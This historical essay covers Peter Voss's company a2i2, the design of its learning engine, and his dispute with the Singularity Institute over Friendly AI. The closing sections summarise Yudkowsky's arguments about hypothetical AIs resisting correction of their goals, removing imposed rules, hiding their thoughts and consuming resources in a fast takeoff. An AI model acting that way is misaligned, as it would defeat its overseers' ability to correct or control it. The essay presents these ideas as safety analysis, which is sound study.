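# Peter Voss, Adaptive A.I. Inc. and the case against putting Friendly AI first

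## Voss, his company and the Singularity Institute in 2001

Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2) in December 2001 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn a very wide range of knowledge and skills. At the time, most commercial AI programs did only one job each. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, also wanted AGI to exist, but its researchers thought people had to work out how to give a self-improving machine safe goals before building one. Voss knew them and shared many of their hopes for the technology, but he thought they had the order of work wrong.

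### Voss before 2001

Voss lived in Germany as a child and moved to South Africa at twelve. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, the fullest account of his early career, he started as a production electrician on diesel generating sets and worked his way up to electronics engineer, designing large static inverters (equipment that turns direct current into alternating current). In 1979 he founded Electronic Designs to make microprocessor-controlled systems for industry. He then started Ohio Group, which sold complete computer systems to medium-sized businesses. Its first big success was an enterprise resource planning package, software that a business uses to run its accounts, purchasing and supply chain. Voss told Intel's podcast *InTechnology* that the business grew from a garage to 400 people and a stock-market listing.

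Biographies of Voss give conflicting dates for his companies. Lifeboat Foundation puts the second company three years after the first, while an older version of the same biography, Podbean's *About Peter Voss*, puts it one year after. Both have him taking it public in 1987 "after 13 years", which cannot be right for a firm that began in 1980 or 1982. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, gives a clearer sequence in which Voss started a company at 25, listed it on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange seven years later, and sold his interest in 1993. That fits a start in 1980 and a listing in 1987. Thirteen years is roughly the time from his first companies to the sale, which the other two biographies date to 1992, so the number is probably in the wrong sentence. Voss moved to the United States in 1995.

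Voss says he turned to AI because he was disappointed with software, including the software he was proud of. It had no common sense, could not reason, and could not learn the way people do. He told Intel's interviewer that he then spent five years studying intelligence, while Faggella, in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, says ten. The gap between the sale and the new company was eight or nine years, so he may have studied most intensively for five of them, and ten may be a round number.

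Voss studied the theory of knowledge, psychology and computer science. He also worked on a test of cognitive profiles for use in South Africa, where a test built on Western assumptions would have been of little use, and eventually computerised it. He says the work taught him that metacognition, the habit of automatically picking the mental technique that suits a problem, predicts general intelligence better than anything else. He was recalling this decades later, but it does show that he was more interested in how a mind learns and manages its own thinking than in how much it knows.

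He also worked on ethics. Podbean's biography describes him as largely sympathetic to Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy, and credits him with an essay called *True Morality – Rational Principles for Optimal Living*. The essay is based on rational ethics, the view that people can find sound moral principles by reason, so better reasoning improves their conduct. This view raises the question of whether better reasoning would also improve the conduct of machines.

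### The founding of a2i2

In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, posted to a futurist mailing list on 10 December 2001, Voss (2001) announced that he had started a company with that tentative name. It aimed to develop and sell a general intelligence engine, "probably also the first". He was looking for investors, partners and programmers, from trainees up, and could offer equity and part-time work. They had to be bright and motivated, he wrote, but did not need AI experience because the project covered totally new territory.

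Thirteen days later the name had changed to Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Inc. In *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, Voss (2001) invited potential partners, employees and investors to one-day sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, the first on 29 December and the last on 19 January.

These two messages settle most of the disagreement over when the company began. Podbean's biography dates the founding to December 2001 and Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* to 2001, whereas Lifeboat Foundation has Voss running the company from 2002. He had founded it by 10 December 2001, but two weeks later he was still hiring and calling this stage "incubation", so 2002 is a fair date for the start of organised work. Voss didn't mention risk or safety in either message, but little follows from that, since a recruiting notice is a poor place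 to look for his views on them.

### Who coined "AGI"

Voss often gets credit for helping to coin the term "artificial general intelligence", and claims that credit himself. He told Intel's interviewer that he, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Goertzel's former employee Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) settled on it in 2002 as the title of a book they were writing together. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the term to 2001.

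In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel remembers it differently. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in "2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought was too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel does not mention Voss in this account, but elsewhere he has left open whether Legg or Voss suggested the term.

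Documents from the time suggest that Voss deserves more credit for the term than Goertzel gives him. Voss wrote "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)" in a workshop notice of 23 December 2001, before the date Goertzel gives for the search for a title. By August 2002 the phrase was in the book's subtitle. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) refers to the forthcoming volume as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. So Voss was using both the term and its abbreviation at least as early as anyone else in the group.

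He was not the first to use the phrase. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might destabilise the military balance between states. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over from humans in essentially any industrial or military operation. Goertzel says he heard of this paper only some years after choosing his title. It seems that Gubrud used the phrase first, Goertzel's book spread it, and Voss was one of a few people who came up with it again in 2001 and 2002.

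Voss also meant something different by AGI than Gubrud, who defined it by what a system could already do. In his 2002 essay, Voss defined general intelligence as the skills needed to acquire knowledge in any domain, "the ability to learn anything". A system could therefore have AGI in Voss's sense and know almost nothing at first.

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Voss announced his company on the Extropians' mailing list. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes them as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians active in the 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The group's best-known organiser was the philosopher Max More. A cover story on the movement in The Observer (1995) called him the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor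 to have his body frozen after death. Voss's biographies list cryonics, calorie restriction and life extension among his interests, along with an essay called *Extropy NOW!*, and say that Extropianism best embodies his quest to overcome the limits to personal growth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described research fellow, was another prominent member. He met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the list, and in July 2000 the two founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "Singularity" is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. Yudkowsky at first wanted to get there quickly. His 1999 notice for a new mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, was for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". In 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*,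 he wrote that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. That change of mind led to the Institute's central idea. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky separated the problem of creating a mind from the problem of whether that mind would benefit the world, and set out to solve the second through design. The Institute used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay good as it changes itself.

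### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In early September 2000, well before Voss had a company, a subscriber to the Extropian list writing as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people at all. He wrote that in the AI's position he would probably feel that such lesser minds did not deserve his attention and were exploiting him with their puny problems.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that Powers was only describing himself. He argued that evolution gave humans their sensitivity to cheating and exploitation because it was useful in the ancestral environment, and that an engineered mind need not have it. He added that if all "supergoals" (the goals an agent pursues for their own sake) are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask, because it would have nothing better to do.

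That second step looks much weaker than the first, because a mind can lack human resentments and still not care about human requests. Yudkowsky described this danger two days later, on 7 September, in reply to Jon Reeves, who had asked what motive a superintelligence could have for exterminating billions of people. Yudkowsky said it would have none. The worry was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use them "for spare parts".

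Michael Lorrey suggested that an AI, much like an adolescent, would soon realize that it owed its existence to its makers and needed their help to become independent. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, arguing that evolution had shaped the builders and that nobody could conclude from this that a seed AI would behave as they did. A seed AI starts with a small set of abilities and uses them to improve its own knowledge and, later, its own design.

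The exchange then turned to Yudkowsky's claim that one does not perform "research" in this area: "One gets it right the first time." He meant designing an AI that its makers could trust to recover from their errors. He answered the objection that nobody hands a three-year-old the controls to nuclear bombs by saying that there was no choice, and that "locks" and "guards" around a superintelligence might not lock or guard anything. Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time. Yudkowsky conceded that zero errors was improbable, though he had once written a large C++ module that ran without problems. He thought that zero *nonrecoverable* errors should be doable.

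In the same thread, Powers (2000) objected that friendship and reciprocation are human social constructs, and doubted that anyone could teach a machine about friendship without teaching it about enmity. Yudkowsky answered that he was not counting on the AI to reciprocate. He said programmers had to be friendly towards it so that they would tell it the truth and want it to understand, which he considered an engineering necessity for building a coherent mind.

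On 6 September Powers asked what would keep an AI friendly once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there is an objective morality, the AI will replace its initial goals with the true ones anyway. If there is none, he argued, the existential questions have no answers, and the AI has no reason to drop its initial goals until it finds something better. The first case leaves friendliness uncertain, since nobody could say beforehand what the true morality would require of humans.

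Others on the list were less worried. In the same thread, Osborn (2000) argued that a conscious mind can see itself reflected only through emotional contact with other conscious beings, and that a predator loses this contact because it has to hide part of its nature. He thought any smart conscious being would work this out, so a conscious superintelligence would probably be safe. He still wanted to talk seriously with it before putting it online, and he did not extend his conclusion to a superintelligence without consciousness.

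How much to worry about AI also depended on how fast it would advance. In October 2000, in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky contrasted Goertzel's expectation of a slow rise within a human economy with his own "very-rapid-transcendence scenario". These are now known as a soft takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human to far greater intelligence slowly enough for people to intervene, and a hard takeoff, in which this happens too fast for them to intervene. The following month, in *AI safeguards*, More announced plans for a 2001 retreat where the Extropy Institute would discuss the pace of AI and whether safeguards were feasible. He already hoped to make a runaway takeoff less likely by promoting the convergence of humans and their technology.

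Voss and Yudkowsky therefore worked in the same small community, and continued to do so. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for a book that Voss also contributed to. Voss later appeared in the Singularity Institute's interview series, and his biographies list a session under both men's names at a colloquium on the law of transhuman persons.

The Institute held that people had to design safe goals before building any self-improving AI (the friendliness-first position). Voss thought they would best learn how to make such a system safe while building and teaching one (the build-first position).

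## General intelligence as the ability to learn: the a2i2 engine

Voss described a2i2's design in *Essentials of general intelligence*, which he put online in August 2002, eight months after announcing the company. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) reprinted it in *Artificial General Intelligence* with only small changes of wording, so the book chapter describes the system as it stood in 2002. The essay deals mostly with abilities at roughly the level of an animal. Voss left out some details of the algorithms because the company owned them, so a reader can follow how he wanted the parts to fit together but could not rebuild the system from the text.

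### What Voss meant by general intelligence

Voss defines intelligence, in the broadest sense, as the ability to achieve goals. A more intelligent system can cope with more complex and more novel situations, so a thermostat ranks at the very bottom of the scale. General intelligence is more specific. It is the ability to learn anything, and it depends little on what a system already knows. In a December 2005 lecture, Voss (2006) gave the example of dictionaries, which contain a lot of knowledge but are not intelligent.

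The learning has to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. Autonomous means that the system learns from whatever its senses take in and from its own experiments. Learning has to be goal-directed because the world offers far more data than any system could use, and goals help to decide what is worth learning. Designers may hard-wire these goals, people may set them from outside, or the system may generate its own. Adaptive means that new knowledge connects with old knowledge and changes when the surroundings or the goals change.

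Voss accepts that generality reduces performance on individual tasks. He writes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have won if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct airline traffic and diagnose diseases. He also treats generality as a matter of degree, running from the fixed responses that genes produce, through the flexible learning of a dog, to human learning. He could therefore regard a program with an animal's abilities as a step towards AGI, even if it did nothing a person would find impressive.

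Voss's definition makes progress hard to measure. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's introduction to the 2007 book, describes intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. They think a definition should concern what a system does, not how it works inside. An examiner can check whether a system meets their definition by setting it tasks. Under Voss's definition, the examiner also needs to know how the system got its ability, since a program that learned its way through a maze may run it just as well as one whose author typed in the route. Voss admitted that researchers had not agreed on any test of low-level general intelligence, and expected to develop better measures as the project went on.

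### The main design choices

The essay lists twelve choices that set the project apart from most AI research of the time. Five of them shaped the engine most.

Most importantly, the system should learn its knowledge and skills. The engine would have no conventional database of facts and no programs for particular skills. Everything it learned would go into one network, and programmers would write only the code that made learning possible. Voss had a commercial reason for this as well as a theoretical one. Businesses at the time used expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, and each new application needed its own expensive programming. These systems were also brittle, meaning they failed on data outside the range their programmers had planned for. A system that could learn a new job would avoid both problems, and it could keep its own knowledge up to date.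 Voss considered such a system a seed AI, which would much later improve its own design too.

He also wanted the system to learn in real time, while sensing and acting. Many AI systems learned in batches from a fixed set of data and could not adapt beyond it without retraining. Back-propagation, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts the connections in a network to reduce its errors on examples with known answers. Voss considered it one of the most powerful methods available but badly suited to learning one experience at a time. He also complained about researchers who select and tidy the data before giving it to their program, because then "this additional intelligence resides in the human, not the software". An AGI would have to decide for itself where to look and in how much detail.

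The third choice concerned concepts, which Voss thought were probably the most important part of the design. He wanted them to be grounded, so that each concept got its meaning from the system's own perception and action. If a programmer types in that cats are animals, the program has a symbol for "cat" but has never perceived anything the symbol refers to. A grounded concept would be a cluster of patterns that came in through the senses, with a range of acceptable values for each feature. These ranges would have to shift with context, just as people mean different distances when they call a parked car or a planet "near".

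It is unclear how well the first version of the engine could meet this requirement. Voss planned to train and test it in a simulated two-dimensional world, because he thought robots would add cost and complexity without adding much to the theory. He thought it was simply a mistake to believe that an embodied system must have a physical body. The simulation could show whether the mechanism for forming concepts worked, but a concept of a door learned from coloured shapes on a screen would be a concept of those shapes, and the system would still have to learn about real doors separately.

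Fourth, Voss wanted to engineer the system's functions rather than evolve them. In evolutionary programming, a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps those that score best and varies them again. Voss considered this very inefficient and thought the results were opaque, because the process selects programs for their scores and not for how well people can understand their design. He also thought general intelligence would be especially hard to evolve because no known function measured it along a single scale, so evolution would have nothing definite to optimise.

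Marcus Hutter, another contributor to the same book, had defined such a measure of general intelligence mathematically, along with an ideal program, AIXI, that would maximise it. But AIXI assumes infinite computing power, and Pennachin and Goertzel considered even Hutter's finite variant useless for building AGI in practice, because it searches all possible programs up to a certain length. Voss's objection therefore holds for anything an engineer could have run in 2002.

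For similar reasons he did not want to copy the brain. He wrote that it is much easier to build planes than to reverse-engineer birds, and that a designed system could have things brains lack, such as a way to retrace its own decisions step by step or direct access to all its parameters. He expected engineered systems to be easier to understand and debug. This fits awkwardly with his statement elsewhere in the essay that he will cope with complexity through "a willingness to experiment and implement poorly understood algorithms". Even if the programmers understood every line of their code, most of what the system knew would be in a network that had organised itself.

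The last of the five choices was to build animal-level cognition before abstract thought, language or formal logic. Voss argued that high-level thinking needs only modest structural improvements over animal cognition. As evidence, he cited the small genetic differences between humans and other higher animals, how quickly the human mind evolved, and how children develop. He saw the core challenge as matching the conceptual learning of a higher primate or a young child, and considered work on language, logic or robotics "a costly sideshow" until someone had done that.

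This evidence is weaker than Voss suggests. A small genetic difference can have large effects, and a step that was quick by evolutionary standards may still be hard for an engineer who doesn't know what it was. Voss also argued that a system could manage with very limited senses and movement, since Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking were highly intelligent despite severe disabilities. But Keller had touch, and Hawking was an adult when his illness disabled him. Both also had human brains, which is the part Voss was trying to build.

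### How the engine stored and matched patterns

The software had three main parts. Probes connected the engine to the outside, a cognitive core held everything the engine learned, and a layer of control logic ran the processing cycle and passed data between the probes and the core. The programmers wrote it in C#, then a new Microsoft programming language.

a2i2 called its pluggable sensors and actuators "probes". An input probe could take in images, sound or raw data from a keyboard, a database or the internet. Each probe had feature extractors, routines that turned raw data into measurements such as colour or size, and controls for focus and resolution. The engine could use these controls to examine one part of a scene closely and ignore the rest. The core received a vector, a list with one number for each feature.

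The core kept all its data in a single structure of nodes and links. One can picture each stored pattern as a node in a space with one dimension for each feature, where similar patterns cluster together. The engine could search by any feature, so it could categorize things flexibly. It could also fill in the rest of a pattern when given only part of it.

New inputs rarely match old ones exactly, so each stored pattern had a fuzzy tolerance, a margin within which the engine would treat another pattern as similar. These margins could change with experience. When several stored patterns resembled the input, the engine could pick the best match, return the whole group or make a forced choice. Voss describes the method as adapted from lazy learning, in which a program stores examples as they arrive and puts off generalising until it has a question to answer. This suited him because he wanted the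 engine to learn in real time, and a new example is available at once, but the store keeps growing.

The engine limited the number of stored patterns in two ways. If a new pattern fell within the noise tolerance of an existing one, the engine merged them, which Voss calls "nudging", and gathered some statistics in the process. He compares nudging to Hebbian learning, the idea that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The engine also deleted patterns that turned out to be unimportant, though Voss says only that this was determined by "various criteria".

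Because the algorithms were proprietary, a worked example can only illustrate the general idea, with invented numbers and the simplest possible rule. Suppose that the engine measures two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and has stored the pattern (0.40, 0.70) with a tolerance of 0.10. Now the input (0.44, 0.66) arrives. It differs from the stored pattern by 0.04 on each feature, so the straight-line distance between them is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057. That is within the tolerance, so the engine treats the input as another instance of the same thing and moves the stored pattern slightly towards it:

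new value = old value + rate × (input − old value)

With a rate of 0.1, the stored pattern moves a tenth of the way and becomes (0.404, 0.696). The engine creates no new node. If the next input is (0.70, 0.20), it lies about 0.58 away, far outside the tolerance, so the engine stores it as a new node.

With a tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.10, the first input in this example would also have become a new node, and the engine would have begun to fill its memory with near-duplicates. With a very large tolerance, it would have merged things that are really different. The rate controls how quickly new experience replaces old. After ten inputs at (0.44, 0.66), the stored pattern would have moved about 65% of the way there, to roughly (0.426, 0.674). A pattern can therefore keep up with a changing environment, but it can also drift away from something the system ought to remember. Voss seems to have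 had this drift in mind when he listed the ability to freeze important knowledge as a desirable feature.

The network could also change its shape. Voss took this feature from Growing Neural Gas, an algorithm Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. In that algorithm, nodes move towards the data, and the program adds more nodes where the existing ones represent the data badly. The density of nodes in a2i2's engine could depend on the system's goals as well as on the data, so regions that mattered for a task could have many finely separated patterns while others needed only a few.

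### Links, actions and the system probe

The engine recorded how its stored patterns were related: whether they occurred at the same time or in sequence, lay near each other in space, or came through the same sense. When it recognised one pattern, activation spread along these links to related patterns and made them easier to recognise, an effect psychologists call priming. In a hypothetical example, a blurred object with a spout might match a kettle and a watering can equally well. If the engine had just recognised a cooker and a sink, activation from those patterns would favour the kettle.

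The engine controlled how far the activation spread and how fast it faded. The activation and current sensory input together served as the system's short-term memory. If activation was strong and there was little sensory input, the engine could "recognise" a stored pattern that was not there. Voss intended to build on this effect, and his list of later work includes processing with no input.

The engine also learned what to do. A programmer could set up some actions in a configuration script, a trainer could teach others, and the engine could find more by trying things at random. The engine linked actions to particular stimuli or to whole situations. Reinforcement learning, in which feedback makes an action more or less likely the next time, strengthened or weakened these links. The feedback came from a goal system, which the essay barely describes, even though that system would largely determine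 what the engine came to value.

The engine could act on its own senses, for instance by moving its focus, and on its own internal settings, as well as on the outside world. It reached the internal settings through what Voss calls a "system probe". An ordinary probe might report the colour of an object, whereas the system probe reported settings such as the current noise tolerance or the rate of exploration, and let the engine change them. This design is efficient because the mechanisms that learn to steer a camera can also learn to tune the learning process. It may also partly reflect the interest in metacognition that Voss took from his work on cognitive profiles. One difficulty is that a system that adjusts its own tolerances changes what it will recognise and remember from then on. Voss wrote that general adaptive systems are harder to tune than specialised ones.

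All of this ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. According to Voss, an early, unoptimised version could process several complex patterns a second against well over a million stored features. That was a respectable speed for such a machine, but a feature is only one measurement within a pattern, so if each pattern had a hundred features, a million features would make up ten thousand patterns. Voss does not give the size of a pattern or say how often the engine recognised one correctly. The figures show that the prototype was fast enough to experiment with, which is all he used them to claim. He expected a system with human-level storage and processing to need very substantial resources.

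### The three planned tests

Voss wanted to know whether the parts worked together without a programmer stepping in. He proposed three sample applications, all in simulated two-dimensional worlds.

The adaptive security monitor watches a detailed scene in which little moves, like the screens and alarm panels of a factory. It first learns the normal state, green, just by looking around. A trainer then shows it examples of minor or known disturbances, which it should label yellow, and it should label everything else red. In normal operation the monitor scans at low resolution. It must learn to look more closely when something looks wrong, before it decides between yellow and red. If the trainers move it to a different building, it should adapt by being there for a while. The test mostly concerns pattern matching and the control of attention.

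In the second test, the sight assistant, the engine controls a movable "eye" that looks at scenes representing rooms. A trainer teaches it to move the eye in response to spoken commands and then to name objects. It should learn to name at least a hundred objects, in varied colours, sizes and shapes and against different backgrounds, and should readily learn new ones. The test requires little language, since each word is a sound that goes with an object or a movement, and grammar would come later.

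The maze explorer relies more on reinforcement. The engine steers a simulated creature through a world of objects, some of which move and some of which are good or bad for the creature. The engine has to learn which are which and find a reliable way around obstacles to hidden rewards. An operator could also train the creature to perform on command, much as one teaches a dog tricks.

Voss reported no scores, error rates or training times for these tests, and no comparison with other programs. He conceded that tasks like these "have been achieved many times before" and were no breakthrough in themselves, and he mentioned a similar site-monitoring system at MIT. He considered it new to do them all without any programming or parameter settings for the particular task.

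This claim is reasonable for a learning system but hard to check, because a programmer can help with a task in ways that don't look like programming it. Someone has to choose the feature extractors, and a good choice for the security monitor might make a disturbance easy to spot before the engine has learned anything. The configuration script could also supply useful actions in advance. Voss had criticised other researchers for leaving the intelligence in the human who prepared the data, and the same criticism could apply here. A convincing demonstration would have used one engine with the same settings on all three tasks, with a published record of everything the programmers changed between them.

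The tests may not have got very far by the time the essay came out. Four months later, in December 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to help design, implement and analyse training and testing tasks. Voss wrote that development had reached the point where the company needed them, which suggests that the engine could do something worth testing by then and that much of the testing was still to come.

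### From animal-level abilities to language and logic

The tests belonged to a five-step plan. The company would build a development framework, then the memory core and its interfaces, then the individual cognitive components. It would then combine these into a working whole at a low level of ability and keep raising that level. Later work would include holding a context for longer, forming abstract concepts, acquiring structured language and learning logic. Deduction would come from activating concepts selectively rather than from a separate logic program.

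The plan depends on the strong claim that Voss had already identified every basic function a mind needs. Abstract thought, language and logic would all be elaborations of the same pattern processing. He called this point controversial and promised to elaborate on it, but later in the essay he mostly lists things to be added. The list makes the claim clearer but doesn't show how, for example, spreading activation would produce a valid deduction rather than an invalid one that merely involves related ideas.

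In his 2005 lecture, *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations*, Voss (2006) described a milestone borrowed from developmental psychology. A system would be "ready to learn" once it had enough competence and background knowledge to study books by itself, so that people no longer had to teach it everything. The lecture shows that Voss still held to his overall plan three years after the essay, though he gave no measurements in it of the engine's progress.

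The company kept to the early part of the plan for some time. According to Adaptive AI's *Job*, a recruitment notice of April 2005, the company had spent more than three years on a proof-of-concept engine and had recently moved to full-scale development. Commercial products would run on the engine, but it would still not be meant for any one application.

In *The Secret is Out*, a much later account of his work, Voss says that he and his colleagues removed all the hand-crafted rules and specialised code from their latest commercial engine and put vision and other perceptual input back. The commercial engine must therefore have moved away from two of the main ideas of 2002, that the system should learn everything and that it should ground its concepts in perception. The new version returned to both and was meant to run on a single off-the-shelf computer. Its developers were teaching it like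 a child, with grounded examples and exercises.

Later progress in AI has counted against the plan's order of work. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) maintained that researchers had made little demonstrable progress towards AGI since the term appeared, and that AlphaZero, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion had no clear path to it. But all three were trained by back-propagation, and ChatGPT's makers began with language, which Voss had wanted to leave until later. ChatGPT can write, translate, program and answer questions on a huge range of subjects, so language evidently mattered more than he had thought. His complaint about learning in batches holds up better, because the network behind ChatGPT acquires most of its knowledge in training and does not update itself with each conversation.

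### Novamente, Cyc and Cog

Voss and Shane Legg wrote the essay's comparison with other projects. They placed a2i2 within embodied cognitive science, which studies how intelligence arises when an agent senses and acts in an environment. But most researchers in that field thought intelligence was always specific to a niche, as a frog's is to its pond, so they built simple machines for narrow settings. Voss and Legg replied that humans can deal with problems well beyond anything one could call their niche.

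The nearest project within the field was Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a head, eyes, arms and hands. Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built it to study how people interact. Voss and Legg considered it more ambitious than other work of its kind but still limited to elementary social and physical interaction. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the two approaches could be combined, since Voss's engine could run inside a robot like Cog. The disagreement was about whether a body was essential, and Voss believed virtual inputs and outputs would be enough.

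Cyc differed from a2i2 much more. Douglas Lenat started it in the 1980s to give a computer common sense by having trained staff write down everyday knowledge in formal logic. Voss and Legg doubted that any number of facts would give Cyc much general intelligence, because it could not acquire knowledge on its own. They also asked whether its concepts of cats and dogs could mean anything to a system that had never seen or interacted with an animal. Pennachin and Goertzel were nearly as sceptical, and thought that Cyc's knowledge might eventually be useful to a mature AGI but covered only a small part of what an intelligent mind needs.

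Novamente was the closest to a2i2 in its aims, and Voss and Legg's criticism of it is more open to dispute. Goertzel's team combined a spreading-activation network, much like Voss's, with explicit structures for logic, cause, space and time. This made it easier to see what the system was representing. But Voss and Legg argued that the designers had to build much of the meaning into the reasoning machinery by hand, so the concepts might lack grounding. They expected Novamente to inherit the brittleness of older AI. They wrote that a2i2 avoided these problems by taking all its knowledge from interaction with an environment.

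Pennachin and Goertzel argued, however, that the difference between logical and non-logical systems blurs in the details, because a rule for uncertain inference is not so different from a rule for passing activation through a network. Whether a system gets its knowledge from experience or from people typing it in may matter more, and Novamente's design included ways of forming logical statements from experience. If these worked, Voss's objection would apply to the reasoning machinery that the designers supplied but not to the knowledge inside it. a2i2 also had built-in machinery, in its rules for matching, merging and deleting patterns. Goertzel's team had implemented only about a quarter of their design, so neither side could settle the matter by pointing to a finished system.

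Their introduction also gives a useful outside description of a2i2, although they were colleagues of Voss and did not test his results. They classed it with neural networks and described several learning methods working on a common network of artificial neurons and synapses. In their account, the team was building increasingly complex "virtual primates". The first sensed the Microsoft Windows environment through visual and acoustic representations and could perform simple actions in it. They credited Voss with combining methods that others had mostly used in isolation. Voss, too, thought the originality lay in the selection and integration of methods. They also said that none of the approaches in the book, including their own, had yet proved successful.

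Voss attributed the lack of progress toward AGI to how few people were working on it. He estimated that 80% of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence, 80% of the rest thought human-level intelligence was impossible or very distant, 80% of those remaining worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the few who were left had a poor conceptual framework. That leaves about one researcher in 625. He called the figures a caricature with more than a grain of truth in it. He also mentioned that some people stayed away because they had moral objections to AGI or were afraid of it, but wrote almost nothing else about safety in the essay.

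## What the Singularity Institute asked of builders

On 15 June 2001, six months before Voss announced his company, the Singularity Institute published version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a very long manual for people with plans like Voss's. It was the background to the Institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI, which recommended to developers, among other things, features that a project might soon need so that later safety work would still fit its design.

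The Institute depended on persuading the people who wrote the code because it expected little from lawmakers. Yudkowsky expected any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later quoted this passage against him in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003).

### Why the goals had to come first

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to stay Friendly however intelligent it became, so he rejected any safety measure that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed. Such a measure would fail once the AI improved.

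The argument for settling the goals first starts from the premise that a mature seed AI would have full access to its own source code, including its goal system, which determines the outcomes it works towards. It would judge a change to its code like any other action, by whether the results were likely to serve its present goals. Yudkowsky thought this explained why such an AI would not simply rewrite its goals. An AI that wanted to help people would expect to help them less without that goal, so it would keep it.

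The same reasoning also protects bad goals. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers decide the third was a mistake. If the AI lets them delete it, its future self will work towards only the other two. That future is worse by the goals the AI has now, so it resists the correction, even if it feels no resentment or fear of death.

A bad goal can also do more damage as the AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic's scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. A weak AI with the same goal would only do mathematics, and its makers might see nothing wrong with it.

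He did not think programmers could solve this by adding prohibitions from outside. If someone replaced a fast sorting routine in a self-improving AI with a slow one, the AI would restore the fast one when it noticed, because speed serves its goals. A rule that served none of its goals would also look like a defect, and the AI would eventually remove it. In his words, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." So builders had to give the AI the right goal architecture before it could rewrite itself.

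This argument assumes an AI that represents its goals explicitly, predicts the effects of changing them and chooses accordingly. Yudkowsky wrote that it applied to mature AIs but not to young ones, which might have no idea that their goals could change. Builders would then have some time to correct the system, and what they must get right in advance depends on how long they have.

Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that an AI could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers had made basic philosophical mistakes. Under these assumptions, nobody gets a second try after a serious error. He compared this caution to that of a bridge engineer, who assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks, whereas a careful investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic. He also argued that an AI running a city's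 traffic puts a few million lives at risk and a superintelligence puts billions at risk, so a 0.1% chance of losing the billions should count for about as much as the certainty of losing the millions.

He also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, which Goertzel, for one, disputed. The bridge comparison is meant to persuade even people who agree with Goertzel, but it works only if builders can add the extra safety without too much extra work. Engineers can overbuild a bridge because they already know how to build bridges. Yudkowsky wrote that designing for the worst case "may not cost as much as you expect", but he had no working system to test this on. He admitted that one could always choose assumptions so conservative that the problem became impossible.

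### Friendliness at the top

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI pursues because it expects it to lead to Friendliness. For example, programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself and little of it helping the people nearby. Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to achieve this by making self-improvement a goal in its own right and ranking it above Friendliness. The programmers want the AI to improve only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so they should give the AI that reason. It would then stop pursuing self-improvement if that ever stopped doing good, whereas an AI with self-improvement as a separate goal would continue.

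Subgoals like these correct themselves, as he showed with some arithmetic. An AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor wants to make a loud noise. It watches a thunderstorm, notices that a bang follows each flash, and concludes with 80% confidence that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash should work 95% of the time. The AI values a noise at 100 and can flash its monitor at a cost of 1, so it expects a flash to be worth

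0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

and tries it. Nothing happens. Out of 100 equally likely cases, there were 4 in which the theory was right and the noise failed anyway, and 20 in which the theory was wrong. The AI's confidence therefore drops to 4/24, or about 17%. After a second failure it drops to about 1%, another flash is worth less than it costs, and the AI gives up. Nobody has to punish it or reprogram it.

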